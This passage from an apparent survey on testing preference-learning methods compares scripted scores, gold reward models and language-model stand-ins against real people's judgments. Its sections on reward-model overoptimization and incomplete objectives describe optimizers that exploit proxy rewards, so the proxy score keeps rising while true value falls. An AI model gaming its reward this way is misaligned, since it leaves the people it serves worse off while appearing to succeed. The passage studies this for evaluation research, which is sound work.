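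Pawel and colleagues accept changing a simulation along the way, since researchers often discover where a method works by doing so, but they object when readers see only the versions that favour the method. They recommend registering a protocol in advance, sharing the code, and rewarding comparisons by people who don't favour any of the methods. For a designed score, the protocol would have to fix the attributes, weights, shape, response model and evaluation measures before the first run. A researcher who later had a good reason to change the score could report results under both versions, so that readers could see whether the change affected the ranking of the methods.

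## Where written scores and people part

Even if a researcher fixes a score in advance, hides it from the method and varies its shape, the score may represent a preference that nobody holds. One direct check is to have a script and a person label pairs from the same tasks, train the same methods on each set of labels and compare the results. Two papers did this for simulated robots in 2023. Their results are now out of date, but they still show how much a change of labels can affect performance.

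### Human and scripted teachers

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) questioned the usual model of how people compare clips of a robot. That model gives each moment a reward based only on what the robot is doing then, and adds up the rewards with equal weight. In their model, the reward can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and some moments, such as a fall, can count for more than others. They compared it with the usual model and with one that takes earlier moments into account but weights all moments equally.

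In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. Human teachers compared pairs of three-second clips. They were told to put reaching the goal first, but to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. The scripted teacher picked the clip with the higher total task reward. In one pair, it chose a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the person chose the other robot. In another, only the person took the robot's direction into account. The paper describes the AntMaze reward as zero except near the goal. That would leave most pairs tied, so the script presumably used some measure of distance in these examples.

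The researchers trained agents on both sets of labels and scored every agent by the tasks' own rewards or success rates. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over four datasets.

| Tasks | Labels from | Usual model | Rival with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Script | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| AntMaze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | Script | 80 | 86 | 80 |
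| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of label in the maze and robot arm tasks. In hopping and walking, the top method changed from the rival with the script's labels to Preference Transformer with people's labels. This change is weak evidence because it depends on a single hopping dataset, where results varied greatly between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer leads with both kinds of label.

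The gaps between the methods changed more than their order. On one medium-sized maze, all three methods scored 65 or 66 with the script's labels. With people's labels, the usual model scored 31, the rival 63 and Preference Transformer 70. A researcher who tested only with the script would have had no reason to choose one method over another.

The human teachers were the researchers themselves, following their own written instructions. Their labels therefore show how experts apply a rule by eye, and other people might have judged the clips differently. The researchers also scored the agents with the task reward even when the labels came from people, so an agent got no credit for avoiding behaviour that people disliked but the reward ignored. They partly made up for this by comparing the agents' behaviour without knowing which method produced it, and they preferred the agents trained with Preference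 Transformer.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, tested DPPO, which trains the agent to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones, without learning a reward. They compared it with two versions of Preference Transformer, which learns a reward and then uses either IQL or CQL to train the agent on it. With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six running, hopping and walking tasks, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With a script's labels, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well, but the CQL version did much worse. The three methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of labels.

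Both versions learned their rewards in the same way, so the drop must have depended on how CQL used the reward. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the two weaker methods did better on average with the script than with people, whereas here one method did worse. No fixed correction would therefore convert a method's score on a scripted test into its score with people.

An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their main comparison because they found a bug in it. The goal moves from one attempt to the next in the recorded data but stays in one place in the test environment. When they fixed the bug, the average score of IQL trained on the true reward fell from 61 to 7. Kim and colleagues also used IQL, and their AntMaze scores look like those from the uncorrected version. The bug applied to both kinds of label, so it can't easily explain why their results differed, but the gaps might have been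 different in a corrected maze.

### Judging a clip by its rewards or its decisions

A script can also go wrong because someone who agrees completely with the reward function might still not judge a clip by adding up its rewards, as the example of the robot heading the wrong way shows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared adding up the rewards with a rule based on how good the decisions in the clip were.

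Let S be the total reward in a clip. The summed-reward model applies the Bradley-Terry model to these totals, with a sensitivity of 1. The alternative uses the clip's regret. If V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position, then, in a task without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

Here, a clip's regret is the reward lost by making its moves instead of the best possible ones. This differs from the simple regret of a recommendation. The regret model also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with regret₂ − regret₁ in place of the difference in total reward, so the clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

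Suppose each step costs 1 point and a robot starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen.

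When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues add up the expected loss from each action instead. A good decision has no regret even if it turns out badly, and buying a lottery ticket counts as the same mistake whether it wins or loses. This assumes that people judge decisions rather than results, and that they can recognize a good decision. The researchers suspect that people can judge either one, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

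They proved that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model always contain enough information to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons generated by summed reward don't always contain enough. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free teacher who compares single outcomes by reward ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so the agent can't learn from her answers whether to gamble.

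A second problem arises even with noisy answers. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes a reward of -1 into a reward of +1. Both clips in a pair have the same number of steps, so their totals rise equally and the summed-reward model predicts the same choices. But the robot's best behaviour changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. Regret doesn't have this problem because it changes when the best behaviour changes.

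Knox and colleagues then ran a recovery test on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Each model learned from answers it had generated itself. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often for every number of answers they tried, with and without noise. This shows that regret-based answers would be more useful to a learner if people gave them, but not whether people give them.

The researchers needed people whose reward function they already knew, so they taught one to online participants through a game. Participants drove a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, earning 50 dollars in the game for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, coins added a dollar, and roadblocks subtracted one. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people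 who had misunderstood the task or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Log loss measures how well each model predicted participants' answers, and lower is better. Tossing a coin scores 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them closely. Part of the error was unavoidable because participants could also answer "same", which neither model allows for.

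Another test used pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3), a preference that summed reward alone can't explain.

The researchers also used the human answers to learn reward functions. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without them, it did worse than random driving. The regret model also takes more computation because it has to estimate the best possible future from each position, which is manageable in a small grid but much harder in a complex task.

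Most scripted teachers in reinforcement learning, including B-Pref's, compare clips by their total reward. The van experiment suggests that such a teacher can have the right reward function and still give answers that people wouldn't. The problem is smaller for whole outcomes such as bus timetables. The two models make identical predictions when both clips start from the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

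### Checking a score against plain judgments

Some written reward functions have flaws that can be found without an experiment. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check compares a function with people's judgments about which outcome is better. For example, almost anyone would rank a completed trip above leaving the car parked, and leaving it parked above a crash.

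A handwritten score function can easily get this order wrong. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash. A car that drives 300 metres and then crashes gets 200 points, while a parked car gets none. Each number might look reasonable on its own, and the mistake appears only when someone adds up the points for whole trips.

Another check is whether the function implies sensible decisions under risk. A function can rank every outcome correctly and still imply absurd decisions if the gaps between its scores are wrong. If a completed trip is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, the order is right. But with a 10% chance of a crash, driving is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as staying parked. The function therefore scores driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 10%, including at risks no passenger would accept.

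Researchers could apply the same checks to any designed score. Under SEED-SET's grid score, priority − 0.5 × cost, a plan with no priority and no cost would get 0, which beats all four illustrative grid plans discussed earlier. Those scored between −0.85 and −0.30. The stakeholder may prefer building nothing to building any of them, but that is worth checking before using the score to compare methods.

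### One score for a group

Most designed scores represent a single stakeholder, even when that stakeholder is called a council or a community. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variety in people's preferences this can hide. The researchers studied how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply its campus with carbon-free energy by 2045. They used a computer model to produce 691 possible energy systems and interviewed university managers, building staff, student and staff representatives, energy experts and others about what mattered to them. Two people answered jointly, so 12 people provided 11 sets of preferences.

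The stakeholders weighted 11 attributes, including running costs, land use and exposure to price changes. Most gave economic performance the most weight and quality of life on campus the least, but the weights on economics, the environment and security of supply varied widely. One stakeholder gave the diversity of energy sources no weight, because more kinds of equipment would need more staff. Another gave it little weight because diversity of suppliers matters too. The first objection also casts doubt on the researchers' assumption that more diversity was better.

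One stakeholder with long professional experience in the field declined to weight the environmental objectives, and found it difficult to make general statements based on the chosen attributes. A formula cannot represent that answer. A weight of zero would make the expert look indifferent to the environment, and the group's average would attribute to the expert a judgment they had declined to make.

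The researchers also asked for the attribute level that each stakeholder considered halfway in value between the worst and the best. The resulting value curves varied considerably, although most showed that improvements mattered more when performance was poor. Stakeholders also largely rejected the full compensation that a weighted sum allows. Bergup and colleagues therefore used

score = (sum of wⱼ × vⱼ^γ)^(1/γ)

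where wⱼ is the weight of an attribute and vⱼ is its value from 0 to 1. With γ at 1 this is a weighted sum, and as γ approaches 0 it becomes the multiplicative form. They set it to 0.2, close to the multiplicative end.

No plan was in the top 10% for all 11 stakeholders, and the cheapest was in the top 10% for only three. Stakeholders with similar rankings did not necessarily have similar roles, so a separate score for each type of institution would not have captured the differences. However, every plan in anyone's top 10% made full use of deep geothermal energy and waste heat from the data centre.

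These rankings come from formulas fitted to interviews, since nobody could have ranked 691 plans by hand. The researchers assumed straight-line value curves for the less important attributes and used the same γ for everyone. Many plans had nearly equal scores, so small errors could have moved some of them in or out of a top 10%. The formulas also left out the reliability of the energy system, which several stakeholders had called important but the model could not calculate. The differences in the weights are more direct evidence because they come from the stakeholders' own answers.

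A test with a single average score can't show who loses. Suppose half the bus council thinks saving a million is worth 1.5 minutes of waiting and the other half thinks it is worth 16. The first half would choose timetable B and the second half C. With the average value of 8.75 minutes, A scores best, so a method that recommends A has zero regret. But the first half loses the equivalent of 2.5 minutes compared with its favourite, and the second half loses 6. A may be a fair compromise, but the council would have to decide that, and using the average score assumes it already has.

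Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching all their participants the same reward. In their ethics statement, they call the assumption that many people's preferences can simply be combined "convenient-but-flawed".

Even one person's answers may not match a single score. Participants in the kidney allocation study, for example, sometimes departed from their usual answers. Suppose someone does so 15% of the time, independently on each occasion. A script that always gave her usual answer would agree with her 85% of the time, but her own answers to the same question on two occasions would agree only about 75% of the time. So if a script agrees with a person 75% of the time, it could be a poor copy of her, or it could agree with her about as often as she agrees with herself.

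### Why optimization makes small errors matter

A written score might agree with a person about most options and still lead to a bad recommendation, because a method that searches for the highest score will find options the formula overrates as well as options the person would like.

Suppose an option's score is its true value to a person plus an independent error, and the true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In 75% of random pairs, the option the person prefers has the higher score. If a method chooses the highest-scoring of ten options, the chosen option's true value is on average 1.1 above that of a typical option, and its score is another 1.1 too high. With 1,000 options, both figures rise to 2.3, so the person gets a better option but the error in its score doubles. The average difference in true value between the person's favourite option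 and the chosen one also grows, from about 0.45 to 0.95.

With random errors like these, searching more still helps. An omitted attribute can do more damage, because the search may push every option in the same wrong direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a person who cares about several attributes and an optimizer whose score includes only some of them. They assumed that the person always benefits from more of any attribute, that all the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the optimizer continues until it can't raise the score further.

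Under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts towards the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identified conditions under which optimizing any incomplete score for long enough makes the person arbitrarily badly off.

For example, suppose the town has 12 million to divide between daytime and evening buses. The council's true value is the square root of daytime spending plus the square root of evening spending, so each extra million on either service helps less than the last. The researcher forgets the evening buses and writes a score with only the daytime term.

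| Daytime spending | Evening spending | Written score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.73 | 4.73 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.00 | 4.73 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

If the town now spends 3 million on daytime buses, raising the written score helps the council until spending reaches 6 million, and every further rise makes the council worse off. This can make a test rank methods in the wrong order. A weak method that stops at 9 million scores 3.00 and a strong one that reaches 12 million scores 3.46, so the strong method wins even though the weak one would serve the council much better. Trained reward models can fail in a similar way when an optimizer pushes them too far.

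The result depends on its assumptions. If better daytime service also improved evening service, perhaps because both used the same new buses, raising the score could help both. A legal minimum for evening service would limit the damage, as would choosing from a short list of reasonable timetables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better if she can revise the score during optimization, but a designed score normally stays fixed throughout a test.

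Researchers can check for this problem whenever they have measured an attribute but left it out of the score. For instance, if fairness and resilience fell as SEED-SET's grid score rose, the researchers could ask a stakeholder whether the trade-off was acceptable.

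## Trained models and language models in place of a written score

People can write a formula that rates a bus timetable from its cost and average wait, but not a convincing one for the quality of a chatbot's advice. Researchers who study tasks like the second still need a way to rate thousands of options with little effort. Some use a model trained on earlier ratings, and others ask a language model to answer as the stakeholder would.

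### The gold reward model

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of replies. It reads a question and a reply and returns a number, and the developers then train the chatbot to earn high numbers. If they push this too far, the chatbot finds replies that the reward model overrates, and its real quality falls. Finding out when the fall begins would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by letting a second reward model play the part of the people:

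1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true preference. This is the gold reward model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
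4. They optimized a chatbot against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

The gold model works like B-Pref's error-free teacher, with a neural network in place of a known reward function. The researchers also tried sampling the labels according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

They optimized the chatbot in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the chatbot itself. To measure how far either method had moved the chatbot's replies from where they started, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root and R is the gold score minus the starting chatbot's average, the results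 fit two curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α increases the early gain, and a larger β makes the gain wear off sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score is 0.90 with 10 replies, 1.18 with 100, 1.25 with 1,000 and 1.16 with 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising, so anyone who saw only that score would not notice the decline.

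Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still fitted. This is much better evidence than a close fit to the data they used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported and can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies and more labels both gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, improved the gold score no more than stopping early would have, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

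Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. They would make the gains smaller than the proxy's scores suggest, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 options, but searching more would still help. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer replies were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

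The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but can't measure the gap between the gold model and people, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They also suspect that reward models make similar mistakes. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and if the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same reply, the experiment counts it as a success.

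### A gold model without people

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used the same design to test a remedy. They suspected that over-optimization starts when a chatbot writes words that would be very unlikely in the proxy's training data. This was easy to check because the gold model could score every reply produced during training. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs when the replies contained no such words, and on 58%, 62% and 59% when they did.

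The BSPO method assigns a very low value to any word whose estimated probability in the training data is below about 1 in 10,000. The gold score kept rising throughout training under BSPO with all three proxy sizes tested, while under most of the five rival methods it eventually fell.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model trained on human comparisons, but Dai and colleagues trained theirs on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. The "true preference" in their main experiment is therefore a language model's approximation of GPT-4's ratings.

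A gold model is more consistent than people, so they ran a second experiment without one. They trained a reward model directly on UltraFeedback, optimized chatbots against it, and had GPT-4o compare the results. The table shows how often each optimized chatbot beat the one they started from.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
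| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The paper calls this setting "non-synthetic" and describes the results as human evaluation, but GPT-4o made all the judgments. The experiment does show that BSPO still leads when the judge changes. It is weaker evidence that people would prefer BSPO's replies, because the reward model learned from GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4o, a closely related model, then judged the replies.

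### Language models that answer for people

A prompted language model needs no ratings to learn from. The researcher describes a criterion or a person in words and asks the model to choose, as SEED-SET does with GPT-4o.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, TutorDuel, which tests whether a tutoring system can learn which of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, a student prefers. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna plays students described in short profiles. Language models can favour whichever answer comes first or carries a particular letter, so the researchers swapped the order and the labels for each pair of answers and collected 16 choices. They turned these choices into a probability, then fitted a Bradley-Terry score to the probabilities for each student and question.

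A score obtained this way is less likely to conflict with the model's choices than one written separately, as in SEED-SET, but it can't represent a cycle of preferences. The researchers also stored the probabilities and used the same random draws for every method, so the same question at the same point gets the same answer under any method.

To check gpt-6-luna as a stand-in for students, two of the researchers read the profiles and judged 204 comparisons themselves. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74.0% of the time and the other's 73.0%, while the two researchers' choices matched each other 69.6% of the time. The difference could be chance, but the model seems to interpret a profile about as well as a second researcher would. No students took part, so the check doesn't show that real students choose as their profiles suggest.

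Other researchers use a panel of simulated people. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) created 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and had a language model rate 2,000 chatbot answers as those personas. Ten other prompted judges each rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The task was to predict the personas' ratings from the judges' ratings.

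In the main experiment, the correct rating for each answer came from one persona picked at random. An interpretable statistical model explained about 58% of the variation in these ratings. With the average of all 14 personas as the correct rating, the same kind of model explained about 70%. For single personas, the share ranged from 44% for the child to 69% for the student.

Averaging removes disagreements that the judges' ratings can't predict, so the increase from 58% to 70% doesn't mean that the predictions suited anyone better. As with the divided bus council, a result that fits the average perfectly can still be wrong for each person. Sprejer and colleagues recognize that the choice of ground truth affects their results and propose calibrating the ratings against a small human sample.

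### Matching one person's choices

Few studies compare a stand-in's choices with those of the person it represents. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did so for 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments on pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, they chose the more helpful or less harmful reply, or said they had no preference. Four language models then tried to predict each person's answers, first with no information about the person and then with up to eight of that person's earlier judgments. In some versions, the models also received the annotator's spoken explanations or a record of clicks and reading times.

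| Source of the prediction | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Language model, no personal examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| With personal examples, average of 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended set-up | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended set-up used eight examples with the annotator's explanations. He et al. chose it after comparing all 64 set-ups on the same judgments, so its reported results probably overstate its performance slightly. Explanations improved the predictions, but records of clicks and reading times often made them worse.

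Always guessing an annotator's most frequent answer, without reading either reply, would have done about as well as the average set-up. It would have been 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. Examples from the right annotator did work better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, which suggests that the language models learned something about individuals. But the models were worst at imitating people who often disagreed with the majority. A panel of such stand-ins would probably agree with one another more than the real people do, which would make it a poor test of how a method handles minority views.

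The accuracy figures have no known upper limit to compare against, because nobody asked the annotators the same question twice. The models were also no longer new when the paper appeared, but a newer model won't necessarily do better. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which compares simulated and human design preferences, GPT-4.1 had an average order agreement of 0.48, compared with 0.35 for the later GPT-5.2. *Distorted Perspectives* also reports that featureless personas produced much the same preferences as detailed ones based on real participants. If so, a long and careful profile may make a simulation look realistic without changing many of its answers.

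### Simulated customers

The largest recent studies comparing language models with real people test the models as conversation partners. They give only indirect evidence about pairwise preferences, because a model can sound unconvincing as a customer and still choose the same option as a real one. They are more relevant to tests in which the model standing in for a person has to write requests, as in *ParetoChat*.

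Both studies use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests, such as changing an order, from a customer played by a language model. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

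The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs the agent succeeded in, from none to all five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% overall, close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with Americans. The rates differed much more at particular levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

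Some of this gap would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks were in the hardest group through bad luck. But this kind of luck can't explain the differences between groups of speakers, because everyone's results were compared with the same simulated runs. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time against 50.6%), so no single simulated customer could match both groups.

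*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is a larger study, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. Its index of how closely simulators resemble people averages six measures of conversational style, behaviour, task results and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 58.4, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.1.

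The simulators were generally too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and simulators tended to give details that a real customer would leave out. When the agent made a mistake, simulators tried something else instead of complaining as people did. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

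The study's findings on ratings are the closest to preference learning. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as considerably more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. τ-bench's own written rule, which checks the final state of a database, did not match people's views either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% at best partly successful. An evaluation can therefore be wrong because of its simulated customer, its written rule or both.

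### Comparing the three kinds of stand-in

| | Designed score | Gold reward model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Anyone can read the formula | Nobody can read the preference from the parameters | Anyone can read the prompt, but not how the model applies it |
| Realism | Limited to the attributes in the formula | Depends on whose ratings it learned | Can react to any detail, but may react differently from the person |
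| Cost | Almost nothing | Ratings and training at the start, then little | No training, but computing for every answer |
| Repeatability | Exact | Exact if researchers keep the same model | Answers can change with the wording, order and model |

Results that depend on a commercial model can be hard to repeat. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the original τ-bench paper had, but Anthropic had already retired it. Switching to another model changes some of the answers. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models judging on behalf of described users agreed on 78% of comparisons. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.39, or only 39% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

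Transparency makes a stand-in's flaws easier to find, even though it doesn't make the stand-in more accurate. The conflict between SEED-SET's prompt and its designed score was discovered because anyone could work through both by hand. A similar flaw in a gold model might show up only if someone happened to test the right pair of replies.

### Where the circularity goes

Gold models and language models are unlikely to follow the formula that a preference learning method assumes, because nobody writes a formula for how they score. A method that assumes a linear preference can fail when tested against them in ways its designers did not anticipate.

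The stand-in and the method can still share training data. In Dai and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4's ratings shaped the gold model, whose labels then shaped the proxy. If GPT-4 rated confident replies higher than people do, the gold model could learn that bias and pass it on, and a chatbot that learned to sound confident would earn a higher gold score. Sprejer and colleagues face a similar problem because language models supply both the ratings to predict and the ratings used to predict them. A bias common to both would make the predictions look more accurate, a circularity the paper lists among its limitations.

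Prompts can also make an evaluation circular. TutorDuel's profiles can specify how a student likes things explained, and its six tutors differ in how they explain things. The researchers wrote both, so each simulated student is likely to have preferences that the available tutors can satisfy. A real student might care more about whether the tutor remembers last week's mistake, which none of the six styles can provide. In this respect, a profile is a designed score written in words, with the language model setting the weights.

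The system that Puech and colleagues tested uses one language model to estimate how well each teaching style suits a question, so as a precaution they had a different model play the students. They also built a second version of the benchmark with Jev, a model from another developer, as the judge. On the 204 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, Jev agreed with gpt-6-luna 81.4% of the time, but each model agreed with the researchers only 73.5% of the time on average. Language models from different developers can apparently depart from human judgment in some of the same ways, so a result that holds under both could still fail with people.

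## Checking a stand-in against people

The quickest checks on a stand-in take one person a few minutes, while the strongest need a sample of stakeholders and carefully chosen options to show them. It makes sense to do the quick checks first, because a score that fails them isn't worth testing with volunteers.

### Pairs with an obvious answer

The simplest check is to score two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher total reward.

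A harder version uses the risk of a crash at which driving is no better than staying parked, which was 10% in the earlier example. On 10 km trips, that means nine completed trips for every crash halfway, or one crash per 95 km. By this measure, none of the nine functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

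One failure of this kind shows that a score is wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is right. The answers are obvious because the outcomes are far apart, while comparisons between good methods usually involve much closer options. The researcher also has to think of the pairs, so she is unlikely to test an attribute she has forgotten.

### Repeating the test with other scores

The next check needs only computing time. The researcher repeats the test with different weights and shapes and reports whether the ranking of the methods holds. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) gives a small example with three candidates and two attributes. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the candidates rank A, B, C, and the order stays the same at 0.5 and 0.5 and at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.8 and 0.2, A and B swap places.

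Bus timetable D is the best of the four if saving a million is worth between 2 and 6 minutes of waiting. The designed score uses 5 minutes, near the top of that range. Readers who know the range can judge whether the council's priorities plausibly fall within it.

Rankings in real evaluations can be fragile too. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) recalculated the results of an AI competition with 11 teams while varying two settings in the scoring formula. The official winner stayed first only in a narrow band around the official settings. The average Kendall correlation with the official ranking was 0.61, so on average about four in five pairs of teams kept their order.

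The organizers only had to mark the teams' existing submissions again. A preference-learning test takes more effort because the score function also generates the answers the methods learn from. After changing the weights, the researcher has to rerun every method on new answers, or she will penalize methods for having learned the old preference correctly. This produces a larger version of the earlier table of methods and score functions, from which she can report how often each method leads and which score functions reverse the order.

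Ideally, the range of weights comes from people. In the heart transplant study, the average weight on waiting-list survival was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between participants. Varying that weight by only a few hundredths would exclude most participants.

If one method performs best across a wide range of scores, the exact weights hardly matter. But these scores may all leave out the same attribute, and changing the weights would not reveal that.

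### Asking about the options that methods recommend

To find out whether a score agrees with stakeholders, the researcher has to ask them to compare options, and the result depends heavily on which ones she shows. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, the score agreed with the person on 75% of random pairs. When each option in a pair is the highest-scoring of 1,000, agreement falls to about 61%. These options have similar scores, and the score overrates most of them.

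Methods recommend this kind of option, so the sample should include recommendations from every method in the comparison. It should also include some low-scoring options, so that people can spot good ones that the score underrates. The TrueSkill check on SEED-SET used scenarios from the search, but GPT-4o judged them rather than people doing so.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure of agreement between a person and a reward function, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did and what happened. The person ranks a set of trajectories, the researcher ranks the same set by total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings:

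coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 points on average, so the reward ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble form six pairs. If a person disagrees with the reward on this pair and agrees on the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

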